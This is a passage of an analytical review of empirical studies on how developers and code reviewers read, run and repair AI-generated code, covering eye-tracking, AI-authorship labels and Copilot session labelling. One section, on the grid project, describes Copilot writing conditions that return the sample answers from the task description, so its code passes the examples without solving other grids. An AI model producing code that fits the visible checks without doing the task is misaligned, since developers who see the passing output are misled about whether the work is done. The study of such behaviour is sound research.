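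The experiment used a crossover design, in which every participant works under both conditions. Each participant reviewed two files with labels and two without, in alternating order. There were eight orders, with four participants each, so 16 people saw any given block with its label and 16 saw it without. No one reviewed the same block twice, so a comparison for a single block is between different people. The crossover helps because the analysis can use a participant's other blocks to adjust for how fast that person reads.

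### From a coefficient to a percentage

Participants spent more time fixating on the labelled blocks. Khojah and colleagues estimated the effect with a Bayesian model, which combines the data with mild prior assumptions to produce a range of probable values. Its main parts are:

fixation time ~ Gamma(α, β)

log α = baseline + reviewer + γ × label + block + (label × block) + order effects

The gamma distribution suits quantities that are always positive and occasionally very large, such as reading times. Its average is α/β. The label affects α but not β, so it changes the average fixation time by the same factor as α.

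The estimate for γ is 0.33, with a 95% credible interval from 0.09 to 0.56, meaning that the true value lies in this range with 95% probability if the model is right. Because α is on a logarithmic scale, the estimate corresponds to an increase of 39% (exp(0.33) = 1.39), and the interval to increases of 9% to 75%. The data therefore support a real increase, but its size is very uncertain.

The conversion depends on how the researchers coded the label and the blocks in the model, which the paper does not state. The label × block interaction lets the label's effect differ between blocks, so the meaning of γ depends on that coding.

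| Coding in the model | What γ = 0.33 describes | Increase in fixation time | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label 0 or 1, blocks coded around their average | Typical block | 39% | 9% to 75% |
| Label 0 or 1, one block as the baseline | The baseline block only | 39% | 9% to 75% |
| Label −1 or +1, blocks coded around their average | Half the difference for a typical block | 93% | 20% to 206% |

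Khojah and colleagues' examples help narrow this down. On a 6-line block, the label added about 5 seconds to an average of 15, an increase of 33%. On a 25-line block, it added about 15 seconds, or 60%, which implies a baseline of 25 seconds. The researchers describe 60% as the upper end, so the typical increase cannot be 93%, and the last row of the table is very unlikely.

It is harder to choose between the other two. The headline figure could describe only the 6-line block, which comes from one file. That block is first on the researchers' list, statistical software often uses the first category as the baseline, and its 33% is close to 39%. But the figure could equally be an average if the increases on short blocks, which amount to a second or two, are large in relative terms. The researchers' published analysis scripts should show which is right. Until someone checks them, "around 40%"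 is a fair description of the effect on some of the code, but it is uncertain whether it holds for all of it.

Khojah and colleagues also conclude that the extra time grows with the complexity of the code. The two examples fit this, but a constant percentage increase would also add more seconds to a block that takes longer to read. At 39%, the label would add about 6 seconds to the 6-line block and 10 to the 25-line block. The observed increases of 5 and 15 seconds are not far from that, and each comes from comparing two groups of 16 people whose reading speeds differed widely. The largest block had only 25 lines, so their concern about AI-generated pull requests that span entire files is an extrapolation.

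Length is clearly not the only thing that affects review time. Reviewers spent less time on a 5-line temperature conversion that followed the pattern of the functions above it than on the 6-line block, which had nested conditions. Without a label, they spent about 2.5 seconds per line on the 6-line block and 1 second per line on the 25-line block, compared with 3.3 and 1.6 seconds with one.

### Whether shorter saccades mean closer reading

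The "same scrutiny" in the title refers to saccade length. Khojah and colleagues treat shorter saccades as a sign of detailed, line-by-line inspection and longer ones as a sign of scanning or skipping. The label hardly changed saccade length. The estimated effect was 0.01 on a logarithmic scale, with an interval from −0.07 to 0.10, so the true change probably lies between a 7% decrease and an 11% increase. Saccades within the blocks averaged 85 to 110 pixels in both conditions.

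This null result is fairly precise, unlike the one in the 2020 experiment with ten students. The exceptions were the two shortest blocks, of two and four lines, where the averages differed by 20 to 25 pixels in opposite directions. Khojah and colleagues dismiss these differences as about the width of a word. Noise is the most likely explanation, since a two-line block contains few saccades to average.

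The result's meaning for thoroughness is less clear, because researchers disagree about how to interpret saccade length. Bertram and colleagues predicted that reviewers with low trust would search less efficiently and therefore make shorter saccades, but elsewhere in the same paper they associate longer saccades with greater effort. Huang and colleagues interpret longer saccades as a sign that something meaningful has drawn the eye from a distance. Shorter saccades could therefore reflect care, inefficiency or a lack of interesting things to look at.

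*Human Attention During Localization of Memory Bugs in C Programs* (2025) provides some support for Khojah and colleagues. People who found the bugs had shorter average distances between fixations than those who didn't. They also reread code more often, and returned to the faulty line or spent longer on it. Those who failed had usually looked at the faulty line too, but hadn't recognised the problem. Since rereading and extra time were also associated with success, the results don't justify measuring thoroughness by spacing while ignoring time.

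A reviewer can read code more thoroughly with little change in average saccade length. For example, one reviewer might read a 6-line block once, with 50 fixations of 0.3 seconds each, and take 15 seconds. Another might read it the same way, then return to two of the lines and make 17 more fixations, for a total of about 20 seconds. The second reviewer would be more thorough in the usual sense, but their average saccades would be nearly the same length, because rereading a line involves the same small steps as reading it. If the AI label made people reread, one would expect longer total fixation time with unchanged saccade length.

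The same result would appear if reviewers stared longer at each token. To distinguish these possibilities, researchers would need the number of fixations, their average duration, the share of lines each reviewer fixated on and the number of returns to earlier lines. Khojah and colleagues report only total fixation time and saccade lengths.

The layout of the code also limits what we can learn from saccade length. In a block of a few lines, the eye can't jump far without leaving the area of interest, and the width of the text determines how far it must travel from the end of one line to the start of the next. Khojah and colleagues also use the 200-millisecond threshold for fixations. If their software dropped shorter stops, it would have measured the distance between the longer stops on either side, which would make careful reading look more like skipping.

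It would be more accurate to say that reviewers looked at the labelled code for longer, with the same saccade length. The experiment is good evidence for the longer viewing time, but it does not establish whether they also read more of the code.

### What came with the label

The unlabelled blocks lacked highlighting and a prompt, as well as the information that an AI had produced the code. Highlighting attracts the eye regardless of what it marks, and a prompt gives the reviewer something to compare with the code.

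Fourteen of the 32 participants said in interviews that they had used the prompt. Five treated it as a requirement and checked whether the code did what it asked, seven treated it as documentation that helped them understand the code, and two did both. The gaze recordings match these accounts. Reviewers who used the prompt as a requirement looked back and forth between it and the code, while those who used it as documentation tended to read it first and then look back at it less often while reading the code.

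The extra fixation time could therefore come partly from the prompt. The researchers' line counts include only the code, which suggests that they did not count time spent on the comment. But the comment sat directly above the block, so tracker drift could have shifted some of the gaze from the comment to the code. The prompt for the 6-line block has 14 words, which take about 3.5 seconds to read at an ordinary 240 words a minute. If the tracker assigned even part of that time to the code, it would explain much of the 5-second increase. It could not explain the 15 seconds on the larger block.

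An indirect effect seems more important. A reviewer who compares code with a prompt has to look at the code again, which takes extra time. This comparison is direct evidence that the reviewer is checking the code against what was wanted, the deepest level of inspection. The label may therefore have led some reviewers to inspect the code more deeply in a way that could not be detected from saccade length. A one-sentence description attached to a block by a human colleague might have the same effect.

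Khojah and colleagues included the prompt mainly to make the label realistic, and were surprised that reviewers used it. They recommend that tools store prompts and show them on request. Another version of the experiment could separate the effects by giving some blocks the AI label alone, some the label with a prompt, and some a highlighted comment with the same request and a person's name.

The files also came without tests. Bertram and colleagues had found that reviewers looked more at tests when they believed a machine had written the code, and one of Khojah's participants said they would only glance at the code for obvious mistakes and then rely on the test cases. Without tests, a wary reviewer could only spend more time on the code. In a real project, some of that extra attention might go elsewhere, and a tracker that measures only the labelled block would not record it.

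It is also unclear how reviewers read the rest of the file. Those who spend extra time on a highlighted block may have less patience for the surrounding code, which could also contain errors. One participant, a test manager, spent more total time on the files with labels than on those without, but Khojah and colleagues do not analyse total time for the whole group.

The researchers did not measure whether reviewers found the planted errors. They considered this outside the scope of the study and had told participants that their performance would not be assessed. Participants did write comments and decide whether to approve each file, so the researchers could in principle count the errors reported with and without the label. Other researchers would need to repeat the sessions, because sharing the raw data could compromise participants' anonymity. Until someone does one or the other, it is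 unknown whether the extra seconds had any benefit.

### What reviewers believed they were doing

In interviews, twenty participants said they reviewed labelled and unlabelled code in the same way. One, a software engineer with 12 years of experience, had decided early on that "it's all code". But Khojah and colleagues observed that even these participants tended to give the labelled parts some extra attention, and interpret this as unconscious.

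The other 12 participants said they had applied different criteria, depending on how much they trusted AI. Those who trusted it more expected sound logic but poor style, so they checked readability and consistency. Those who trusted it less expected logical errors that tests would miss, so they concentrated on what the code did. Khojah and colleagues found no consistent difference in gaze between participants who changed their criteria and those who did not. Gaze data can show that two people spent 20 seconds on the same function, but not that one was judging the variable names while the other was looking for a wrong condition.

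Greater trust in AI did not always mean less reading either. The test manager trusted AI-written code more than human-written code and claimed not to have paid it much attention, but still spent more time on the labelled blocks. A developer who expected AI to make a broad range of mistakes spent around two minutes on one labelled block and returned to another near the end of the review. These are individual cases, but they are a reason not to use a reviewer's stated trust to predict how long they will look at code.

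Many participants also said they reviewed labelled code more thoroughly. Khojah and colleagues consider this a gap between intention and behaviour, because saccade length did not change. That conclusion assumes that saccade length measures thoroughness. If rereading counts as thoroughness, the participants may have described their behaviour correctly.

### Priority and seniority labels

Reviewers may be responding to AI labels in particular or to any label that suggests a need for care. *An Eye for Trust* (Yabesi, Amini and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence on this, although its experiment did not involve AI-generated code. The researchers asked 37 students to review six jFreeChart fixes, apparently the same ones that Bertram and colleagues had used. They marked each fix as high or low priority and attributed it to a senior developer on $100 an hour or a junior one on $40, instead of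 naming a machine or a person as the author.

Students spent 449 seconds on a high-priority fix and 406 on a low-priority one, and their total fixation time was 271 seconds compared with 236. Both differences were significant. The students also looked more at the relevant unit tests when the fix was high priority, which resembles the response to machine labels in 2020. They accepted 56% of the high-priority fixes and 50% of the others, and decided correctly 70% and 63% of the time, but neither difference was significant.

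The author's seniority had no significant effect on time, accuracy, acceptance or total gaze, although students looked more at the relevant methods when the author was senior. About 68% of participants said priority had not affected their decisions to accept or reject. As in Khojah and colleagues' experiment, people were poor at noticing how a label changed their reading.

Reviewers looked longer at code with a priority label, even though the label didn't change the code or indicate how it was written. This makes it more plausible that part of an AI label's effect is a general response to being asked to take care. The 15% is not directly comparable to Khojah's 39%, because the 15% covers the whole review of a fix and the 39% covers single blocks.

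Comparing absolute gaze figures between these studies is even riskier. When the label named a machine as the author, fixations averaged 254 milliseconds in the 2020 experiment and about 645 milliseconds in the later one, although both gave similar instructions and seem to have used the same fixes. Different trackers and fixation-detection software are a more likely explanation than such a large change in how people read. Comparisons between labels within one experiment avoid this problem because they use the same equipment.

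### Copilot against a human peer

One paragraph in the methods of *An Eye for Trust* describes an experiment in which 37 participants each fixed two bugs with help from either Copilot or a human peer. A figure caption reports that they looked more at outputs, errors and the pane with the project's files when they used Copilot. The rest of the methods, all the statistical tests and the questionnaires concern a different experiment, on priority and seniority. Anyone who cites the paper as a comparison of Copilot with a human partner is therefore relying on that one paragraph and the caption, which include no test or effect size.

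The stray material closely matches the topic of *AI or Ally?* (Salib and Sharafi, 2026), an eye-tracking study in *IEEE Transactions on Software Engineering* of how students rely on Copilot and on human peers. Zohreh Sharafi of Polytechnique Montréal is an author of both papers, so the paragraph may have ended up in the wrong manuscript. If so, 37 could be the number of participants in the Copilot experiment, a figure left over from editing, or a sign that the same students took part in both studies. Nothing in *An Eye for Trust* shows which explanation is right.

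*Exploring Social Signals in Code Review*, a conference paper, also describes 37 participants reviewing Java fixes that varied in priority and author experience, and reports the same pattern of results. It is almost certainly the same experiment as *An Eye for Trust*. The two papers therefore count as one dataset of 37 people, which provides evidence about priority and seniority, not about AI. The stray paragraph does not justify counting another 37 people for Copilot. The caption's claim about outputs and errors is at most a hint that people who work with Copilot check code by running it as well as by reading it.

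### More gaze under a label, less with Copilot

The 2026 reviewers looked longer at code they believed came from an AI. This seems to conflict with the result from the 2022 Copilot sessions, but the experiments differed in several ways, any of which could explain the contrast.

One difference is the task. Khojah's participants had up to ten minutes to judge a file of about 77 lines and only had to write comments. The students in 2022 were using suggestions to build a program, so examining a suggestion took time away from building, whereas examining code was the reviewers' task.

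The label also prompted people to check. Reviewers were briefed about a company policy on AI, and the label then stayed next to the code for the whole review. Copilot's suggestions appear in grey, but once a developer accepts them, they look the same as the lines the developer typed. Even a student who distrusted Copilot would have had to remember which lines it had written.

Khojah and colleagues compared identical code with and without a label, and counted fixation time on a whole block. Al Madi's averages came from different programs and included the tokens that students typed, which attract gaze anyway. Nobody typed any code in Khojah's study, so typing can't explain its effect.

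The participants differed too. Khojah's were professionals who often mistrusted AI and whose employers had policies on using it, while Al Madi's were students using a tool that was new at the time. Four years of experience with AI errors may also have made developers more careful in general, and neither experiment rules this out.

Tang and colleagues' laboratory study comes closer to combining the two situations because it used real Copilot output and told only one group where the code came from. A more direct test would keep accepted Copilot code marked in the editor for half of the participants and compare how often each half rereads it. If participants reread the marked code more, much of the difference between 2022 and 2026 would be due to the label rather than the people or the task.

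## How developers check generated code that contains bugs

Unlike reviewers, who can reject bad code and leave the repair to somebody else, developers who generate code with a tool usually have to make it work themselves, so they can run it, change it or throw it away as well as read it. Barke, James and Polikarpova (2022) described these habits in *Grounded Copilot*, when they knew of only one other usability study of Copilot. They watched 20 programmers, 15 from academia and five from industry, work for 20 to 40 minutes on a task in Python, Rust, Haskell or Java while talking through what they were doing. They had no gaze data. They labelled the recordings by what participants said and did, then built a theory from the labels, a method called grounded theory.

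Barke and colleagues define validation as any behaviour meant to make the programmer more confident that the code matches their intent. Under this definition, a glance that wrongly reassures the programmer counts as validation, just as a thorough test does.

Participants who already knew what they wanted to write checked suggestions by pattern matching, looking for a function name or structure, such as a loop, that they expected. One immediately rejected a suggestion because it used a loop and they wanted a recursive function. Another dismissed a 16-line suggestion after four seconds. Barke and colleagues connect this with a 1987 experiment in which programmers who saw code briefly answered questions about the order of its steps better than questions about its data. Pattern matching should therefore catch a wrong structure more often than a wrong value.

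Participants who did not know how to proceed checked more slowly. Many opened a pane with up to ten alternative suggestions, and some took agreement among them as a sign that the code was right. One had never used Python's networking library but felt "pretty confident" because every suggestion called the same method. Such agreement is weak evidence, since all the suggestions come from the same model and can share a mistake.

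### Seven ways of checking

Developers can check a finished block of code in more ways than a suggestion at the cursor. The table lists the methods that appear in Barke and colleagues' observations and in a laboratory study where Tang and colleagues gave 28 people faulty Copilot code to repair.

| Way of checking | What the developer does | Trace in gaze or logs | What the developer can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
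| Reading through | Works out what the code does, sometimes simulating it line by line | Fixations across the lines | Faults that are easier to see in the output |
| Tracing calls | Jumps to the place that defines or uses a name | Search and navigation commands | Wrong values in correctly connected code |
| Comparing with the prompt | Looks back and forth between the code and the request | Gaze moving between the two | Requirements absent from the prompt |
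| Running | Executes the program and looks at the output or error messages | Run commands and the program's output | Faults that appear only with other inputs |
| Using a debugger | Pauses the program and steps through it | Breakpoints and steps | Faults that appear only with other inputs |
| Editing | Changes part of the code to see whether that helps | Typing, pasting, accepted suggestions | Faults elsewhere in the block |
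| Deleting and starting again | Discards the code and writes or generates a replacement | Large deletions followed by new code | Faults in the replacement |

Developers combine different ways of checking generated code. In a study by Tang and colleagues, 11 of the 28 participants said they first went through all the code to understand it and only then looked for bugs. Some also had Copilot write comments explaining a line they suspected. These comments can help, but they aren't an independent check because Copilot also wrote the code.

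### Twelve bugs in three projects

Tang, Chen and colleagues, in *An Empirical Study of Developer Behaviors for Validating and Repairing AI-Generated Code*, first tried the tasks on nine people, seven of them graduate students. The three projects were a program that finds the path with the smallest sum through a grid of numbers, a calculator with buttons, and a program for managing a zoo. Copilot's code for nine subtasks contained twelve bugs, and the time pilot participants took to repair them varied widely.

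| Project | Subtask | Kind of bug | Average time | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid path | Create the table | Missing case | 8.1 min | 88% |
| Grid path | Reconstruct the path | Missing case, illogical condition, text insertion | 11.8 min | 25% |
| Calculator | Lay out the buttons | Wrong parameter value | 20.4 min | 50% |
| Calculator | Make the buttons respond | Wrong initial state | 5.0 min | 100% |
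| Zoo | Set an attribute's value | Wrong parameter value | 3.1 min | 88% |
| Zoo | Add constructors, which create animals | Wrong component, wrong parameter value | 6.4 min | 100% |
| Zoo | Let a list grow | Fixed size | 9.0 min | 63% |
| Zoo | Read the user's input | Wrong component | 2.6 min | 100% |
| Zoo | Name an attribute | Wrong default value | 3.7 min | 67% |

The success rates measure how many participants fixed a bug, which is harder than noticing it. Half the participants failed to fix the calculator's button layout, although anyone who runs the program can see that the buttons are in the wrong places. A participant who noticed a bug but couldn't fix it counts the same as one who never noticed it, so the rates understate how many bugs people detected. The average time for the button layout exceeds the official limit of 20 minutes, so the researchers can't have enforced it strictly.

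The constructor for lions illustrates the kind of mistake participants faced. The prompt asked for a constructor that takes only the animal's name. Copilot's version gave the lion feathers instead of setting a fur colour, and it did not use the default conservation status, "Vulnerable". Anyone who reads the line can see that the feathers are wrong, but only someone who knows the instructions would notice the missing default status.

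### How much of the time went on reading

In the pilot, participants spent 85.7% of their time "understanding" the code, 10.3% navigating it and 4.0% editing it. Tang and colleagues defined understanding as the time participants spent looking at code without navigating or editing. The fixation data suggest that much of this time was not close reading. Participants made about 525 fixations per task, averaging 467 milliseconds each, for a reported total of 244 seconds, or about a fifth of a 20-minute task.

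The rest could include glances shorter than the 200-millisecond threshold and time spent on the program's output, where the researchers could not map gaze. Participants may also have looked away, or the tracker may have lost their gaze. The 85.7% is therefore best treated as an upper limit on reading, and the fixation total is probably an underestimate.

Participants' pupils were slightly wider while they edited (4.21 millimetres) than while they read or navigated (4.07 millimetres). Wider pupils often accompany greater mental effort, so Tang and colleagues conclude that editing was more demanding. But the difference is only 3% and comes from nine people. The reported p-value, below 0.001, is plausible only if the test treated many pupil readings from the same person as independent.

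### Switching between code and comments

Looking back and forth between the code and the comments was one of the two most common sequences of behaviour in the main study. The comments were mostly prompts for Copilot, so Tang and colleagues suggest that participants were trying to resolve mismatches between the prompts and the generated code. One participant described the task as matching Copilot's output to its input, while another found the constant switching "annoying and challenging".

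The gaze pattern supports this account but does not prove it. Prompts sit beside the code they produced, so developers will often glance at them while moving around a file, and may also reread them to remember what a method is for. Comparing the code with the prompt is still the most natural explanation when developers have been asked to find bugs. But a prompt does not fully describe what was wanted. In the lion example, comparing the code with the prompt alone would not reveal the correct conservation status.

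Tang and colleagues call frequent switching an "LLM-specific" behaviour in their 2024 conference abstract. Their experiment can't establish that, because all 28 participants worked on code from Copilot. The researchers would have needed a comparison group repairing human-written code with equally detailed comments.

### Running, debugging and rewriting

Participants ran the program an average of 7.48 times per task and used debugger actions an average of 2.36 times, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. The gap in actual checks may be even larger, because starting the debugger, setting a breakpoint and stepping to the next line are each counted separately. One debugging session can therefore add several actions to the count, while running the program once normally adds one.

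Participants ran the code to see whether it worked, which was especially useful for the calculator, where the result is visible. They also ran it to locate faults, after inserting statements that print a variable's value or whether a condition is true. In the pilot, people found the debugger more useful for the grid project and error messages more useful for the calculator. One summarised the routine as "eyeball code first and then run it to see error messages". Tang and colleagues suspect that participants preferred printing because they did not know the debugger well. If so, the three-to-one ratio may not hold among professionals.

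Participants also repaired Copilot's code with more code from Copilot. Copilot supplied 363 characters per task on average, compared with 131 that participants typed and 324 that they pasted or moved with the clipboard. Each such repair adds more code to check. In the pilot, participants sometimes accepted Copilot's code and then deleted it, so accepting code was often a way of trying it out.

The evidence that developers delete a whole block and start again comes mainly from interviews. One participant threw out the entire button layout and wrote another. A second, after spending a long time on the details of the grid path code, said that next time they might delete all of it. The pilot's measurements suggest that most participants kept most of each project, though they may have rewritten individual blocks. Tang and colleagues counted the fewest single-character changes needed to turn Copilot's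 original code into the participant's final version. The changes came to 19% of the original length for the grid path, 28% for the calculator and 12% for the zoo.

### Developers who knew that Copilot wrote the code

For the main study, Tang and colleagues randomly divided the participants into two groups of 14 and told only one group that Copilot had written the code. Everyone had a short tutorial on Copilot and could use it during the tasks. Even so, 11 of the 14 uninformed participants said afterwards that they had not realised where the code came from.

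| Average per task, except bugs fixed | Informed | Uninformed | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bugs fixed | 57.7% | 44.6% | 0.042 |
| Fixation time | 254 s | 207 s | 0.050 |
| Average fixation | 493 ms | 438 ms | 0.090 |
| Time reading the instructions | 49 s | 67 s | 0.029 |
| Uses of search and navigation commands | 4.6 | 2.8 | 0.078 |
| Uses of Copilot | 11.2 | 6.1 | 0.093 |
| Uses of the clipboard | 7.8 | 11.3 | 0.017 |
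| Self-rated effort | 6.4 | 5.6 | 0.042 |

The informed group fixed more bugs, about seven of the 12 per person compared with a little over five in the other group. The percentages correspond to 97 and 75 fixes out of a possible 168 for each group of 14 people. The informed group did better on eight of the bugs, equally well on three and worse on one.

Fixation time was 23% longer in the informed group, a difference in the same direction as in the labelling experiment by Khojah and colleagues. The setting was closer to ordinary programming than in that experiment, because participants had to make the code work and nothing on the screen marked it as Copilot's. A single statement before the session seems to have been enough to affect how people worked.

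However, besides identifying the author, the statement may have helped participants recognise the comments as prompts. The uninformed group probably took the same comments for a programmer's ordinary notes, which people may compare with the code less carefully. The informed group also used Copilot almost twice as often, so some of its additional repairs may have come from the tool rather than from closer inspection.

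### How strong the evidence is

Tang and colleagues call results with p below 0.10 "partially significant". At that threshold, about one in ten tests would appear to show a difference even if telling people about Copilot had no effect. The researchers defined eight logged behaviours, seven gaze measures and six questionnaire scales. They also compared bug fixing, time spent on the instructions and the balance of gaze between code and comments, and tested whether this balance was correlated with success. If they tested all of these, they ran 25 tests and should expect two or three false positives.

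Eleven of the reported results have p at or below 0.10, which is more than chance alone would normally produce. But many of the measures overlap. Longer average fixations, for example, also increase total fixation time, so these are not eleven separate pieces of evidence. None of the differences between the two groups meets the strict Bonferroni threshold for 25 comparisons, which is p below 0.002. The smallest p among them is 0.017.

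The way the researchers counted observations is a more serious problem. The informed group's 14 people would produce 42 sessions over three tasks, but the group's average of 4.606 search and navigation commands cannot come from 42 sessions, because no whole number divided by 42 gives it. It does equal 152 divided by 33. The group's averages for Copilot use, clipboard use and effort also fit 33 sessions, and all the corresponding figures for the uninformed group fit 37. The tests therefore probably treated 70 sessions from 28 people as independent, and 14 sessions seem to be missing.

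Treating one person's sessions as independent makes the results look more certain than they are, as treating tokens as independent did in the 2022 Copilot experiment. If two sessions by the same person had a correlation of 0.5, the margin of error would be about a third wider, and the p-value for fixation time would rise from 0.05 to about 0.14.

In the same study, the balance of gaze between code and comments had a correlation of 0.103 with success in fixing bugs (p = 0.066). A correlation that small needs about 320 observations to reach that p-value, so the researchers must have counted each person's attempt at each bug separately. If they had counted each of the 28 people once, the p-value would be about 0.6.

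The difference in bug fixing is the best supported of these results, because it is large and the informed group did better on nearly every bug where the groups differed. Its p-value implies a 95% confidence interval from about half a percentage point to 26 points. The evidence that informed participants read more is suggestive, and the evidence that they used search commands and Copilot more is weaker.

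### A ratio that may be upside down

Tang and colleagues also report a "Time on Code/Time on Comment" ratio of 0.233 for the informed group and 0.179 for the other group (p = 0.093). They conclude that informed developers paid more attention to the prompts, but the ratio as labelled implies the opposite, because a higher value means more time on code relative to comments.

The ratio's label is probably reversed. As written, it means that participants looked at the comments four to six times as long as at the code they had to repair, but in the pilot, names in the code were among the tokens that attracted the most fixations. If the ratio is comments to code, the informed group spent 23 seconds on comments for every 100 on code, and the other group spent 18, which agrees with the researchers' conclusion.

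A rough conversion of the corrected ratio to seconds assumes that the total fixation time covers the instructions, comments and code, and that the average ratio applies to the average times.

| Estimated fixation time per task | Informed | Uninformed |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | 49 s | 67 s |
| Comments | 39 s | 21 s |
| Code | 167 s | 118 s |

Informed participants would then have spent 18 seconds more on the comments and 49 seconds more on the code, though the proportional increase would have been larger for the comments.

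*Developer Behaviors in Validating and Repairing LLM-Generated Code* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) is the seven-page conference version of the study, published under a new title. Its abstract repeats the finding about switching between code and comments but does not mention the ratio, so the ratio's direction remains uncertain. Until the researchers confirm that direction, the ratio is poor evidence that people who know about Copilot concentrate on its prompts.

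### When a successful run replaces reading

For the grid project, Copilot wrote a series of conditions that returned the sample answers from the task description. The code could not solve a different grid, but a developer who ran it on the samples could see the right output and stop checking. Several participants were puzzled by the fixed numbers 1, 2 and 3 when they read the code. One assumed the numbers had a special meaning before realising that Copilot had copied the example output.

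Reading was the better check in this case, but it can miss bugs that running the code reveals. Misplaced calculator buttons, for example, are hard to spot from the numbers in the code but obvious after one run. Looking at the code more doesn't guarantee finding a bug either. In the 2025 study of memory bugs in C, people who missed a bug had usually looked at the faulty line. Developers benefit from both reading and running the code because each check often reveals faults that the other misses.

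A developer can get a correct result without understanding the code behind it. The participant who trusted the networking suggestions told Barke and colleagues that they could now use the library effectively but did not feel they understood it any better.

The gaze experiments of 2026 add little about how developers combine reading code with running it. Alakmeh and colleagues' finding about ignored suggestions concerns code before acceptance, when there is usually nothing to run. The only hints are a remark by one of Khojah's reviewers about relying on test cases and an untested claim about outputs and errors in a caption in *An Eye for Trust*.

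Coding agents complicate the measurement further because they can run the program themselves. The developer may receive a diff and a report of passing tests without having run or read any of the code. Researchers who count logged runs as a sign of checking would have to separate the agent's runs from the developer's.

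## Recorded sessions in which developers' activities were labelled

Editor logs don't record what a developer does between logged events, and an eye tracker shows only where they looked. To find out what the developer was doing, researchers record a session, usually as a video of the screen, and someone watches it afterwards and labels each stretch with an activity, such as writing, thinking about a suggestion, prompting, waiting or reviewing. The researchers can then add up the time spent on each activity.

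Either the developer or a researcher can label the activities. Developers know whether they paused to check code or to plan, if they remember, but they may exaggerate how careful they were. Researchers apply the same definitions to everyone, but they have to infer what a developer was thinking from the screen.

### Labels for the gaps between log entries

*Reading Between the Lines* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2022), a study of 21 Copilot users by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Microsoft, introduced the method to research on inline suggestions. Copilot's log recorded when each suggestion appeared and when the developer accepted it, rejected it or browsed to an alternative. The researchers split each session at these events. Some segments run from a suggestion's appearance to the developer's response. The others run from a response to the next suggestion,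 while the developer types or pauses with no suggestion on the screen.

The participants were engineers, researchers and interns at one large organisation, and 11 of them had never used Copilot. Each had up to 20 minutes for one task, such as training a model on a dataset or adding functions to an existing class, and nearly all worked in Python. Right after the task, a labelling program replayed the recording in segments, and the participant chose a state for each. The researchers kept the delay short because participants had to recall what they had been thinking.

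The labels covered twelve states. Five concerned Copilot: verifying a suggestion, putting off thinking about it, waiting for one, editing the last one, and writing a prompt. Six concerned the developer's other work: writing new code, thinking about new code, editing their own code, testing or debugging, looking up documentation, and writing documentation. The twelfth was not thinking about the code, for instance when away from the keyboard.

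Participants assigned 3,137 labels, and the average labelled stretch lasted between four and five seconds. Verifying suggestions took up 22.4% of the average session, more than any other state. Writing new code came second at 14%, and waiting for suggestions took 4.2%. The five Copilot states together accounted for 51.5% of the time. These shares varied widely between participants, with a standard deviation of 13 percentage points for verifying.

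These shares do not measure extra work caused by Copilot, because nobody in the study programmed without it. Some of the time spent verifying a suggestion probably replaced time the developer would have spent working out the same lines.

A log alone would have missed most of the labelled activity. In one common sequence, a developer wrote code, a suggestion appeared, and the developer kept typing without stopping to verify it. In another, the developer stopped to verify each suggestion and accepted several in a row. The log has a "shown" entry in both cases, but the labels show whether the developer stopped to verify the suggestion. The first sequence fits the eye-tracking result that developers never look at about half of their suggestions.

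### Errors in the labels

Each stretch of a session could have only one label, although people often do two things in five seconds. Participants who typed at any point in a stretch had to choose one of the typing states. If a developer accepted a five-line suggestion, read it for nine seconds and then typed for two before the next suggestion appeared, all eleven seconds would count as writing or editing. The rule therefore probably makes verification after acceptance look shorter than it was.

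For stretches without typing, participants chose the state that had taken up most of the time. A stretch labelled as verifying may include some planning, so the time recorded for each state can be too high or too low.

Participants could also answer that they did not know. They did so 353 times, mainly because the video was unclear or the stretch too short. Two participants gave 244 of these answers. Mozannar and colleagues removed the affected stretches, which made up 6.5% of the session time. They acknowledge that people may have used the labels inconsistently, because each participant labelled only their own session. Nobody else labelled the same recordings, so there is no measure of agreement between labellers.

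The list of states also had no label for accepting a suggestion without checking it or intending to check it later. Participants could type in their own state, but they did so only three times in the whole study. The closest label was "deferring thought", so that state may include some suggestions that developers accepted and never planned to revisit.

### Deferred thought

Deferred thought means accepting a suggestion without fully verifying it, intending to do so later. This can be sensible. Suggestions appear in grey, without the syntax highlighting that helps programmers tell names from keywords, so some developers accept a suggestion just to see it in colour. Others want to see where a series of suggestions leads. In one example from the study, Copilot writes a class line by line, and one line calls a *cost* method that Copilot has not written yet, so the developer can't judge the call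 until the method exists.

Participants labelled 61 stretches this way and accepted the suggestion in 98% of them. They accepted roughly 350 suggestions in all, so about one in six acceptances involved deferred thought. The table compares these suggestions with those that participants verified before accepting.

| | Thought deferred | Verified before acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 76 characters | 69 characters |
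| Mean verification time, before acceptance only | 3.25 s | 3.96 s |
| Mean verification time, including later checks | 15.21 s | 7.03 s |
| Median, before acceptance only | 1.99 s | Not given |
| Median, including later checks | 6.48 s | Not given |
| Followed by a check straight after acceptance | 53.2% | 19% |
| Edited after acceptance | 53% | 18% |

The researchers expected people to defer thought about longer suggestions, but the difference in length was not significant. Developers changed about half of the suggestions they accepted with deferred thought, a much larger share than for other accepted suggestions. An acceptance rate that counts both kinds the same therefore overstates how much code the developer approved. Mozannar and colleagues recommend measuring how many accepted suggestions remain in the code after a certain period, such as ten minutes.

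### Which suggestions the 15 seconds cover

The increase from 3.25 to 15.21 seconds (median 1.99 to 6.48) applies only to suggestions that participants accepted while putting off thinking about them, not to accepted suggestions in general or to all 1,024 suggestions that Copilot showed during the tasks.

These averages appear to include deferred suggestions that nobody checked straight away, though the researchers do not say so explicitly. The reported spread of the times and the result of the significance test together require a sample of at least 50, but only about 32 of the deferred suggestions were checked immediately. If the averages cover nearly all 61 deferred suggestions, almost half of them added no time, so each immediate check must have added about 22 seconds.

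Weighting the table's two columns gives a rough figure for all accepted suggestions. Assuming that every acceptance belongs to one column or the other, mean verification time rises from about 3.8 seconds to about 8.5 when later checks are counted. Measuring only up to acceptance therefore misses more than half of the verification time, even though the fivefold increase applies to a minority of accepted suggestions.

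The mean adjusted time was higher than the median because a few checks were very long (the standard deviation was 20.68 seconds). A typical deferred suggestion received about six seconds of attention in total.

Even the 3.96 seconds that developers spent before accepting a suggestion is much longer than the 0.9-second average look that Alakmeh and colleagues recorded, but that average came mostly from suggestions that developers didn't use. A period labelled as verification also includes any time the developer spent looking at another part of the screen.

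### The share of time spent reviewing an AI's work

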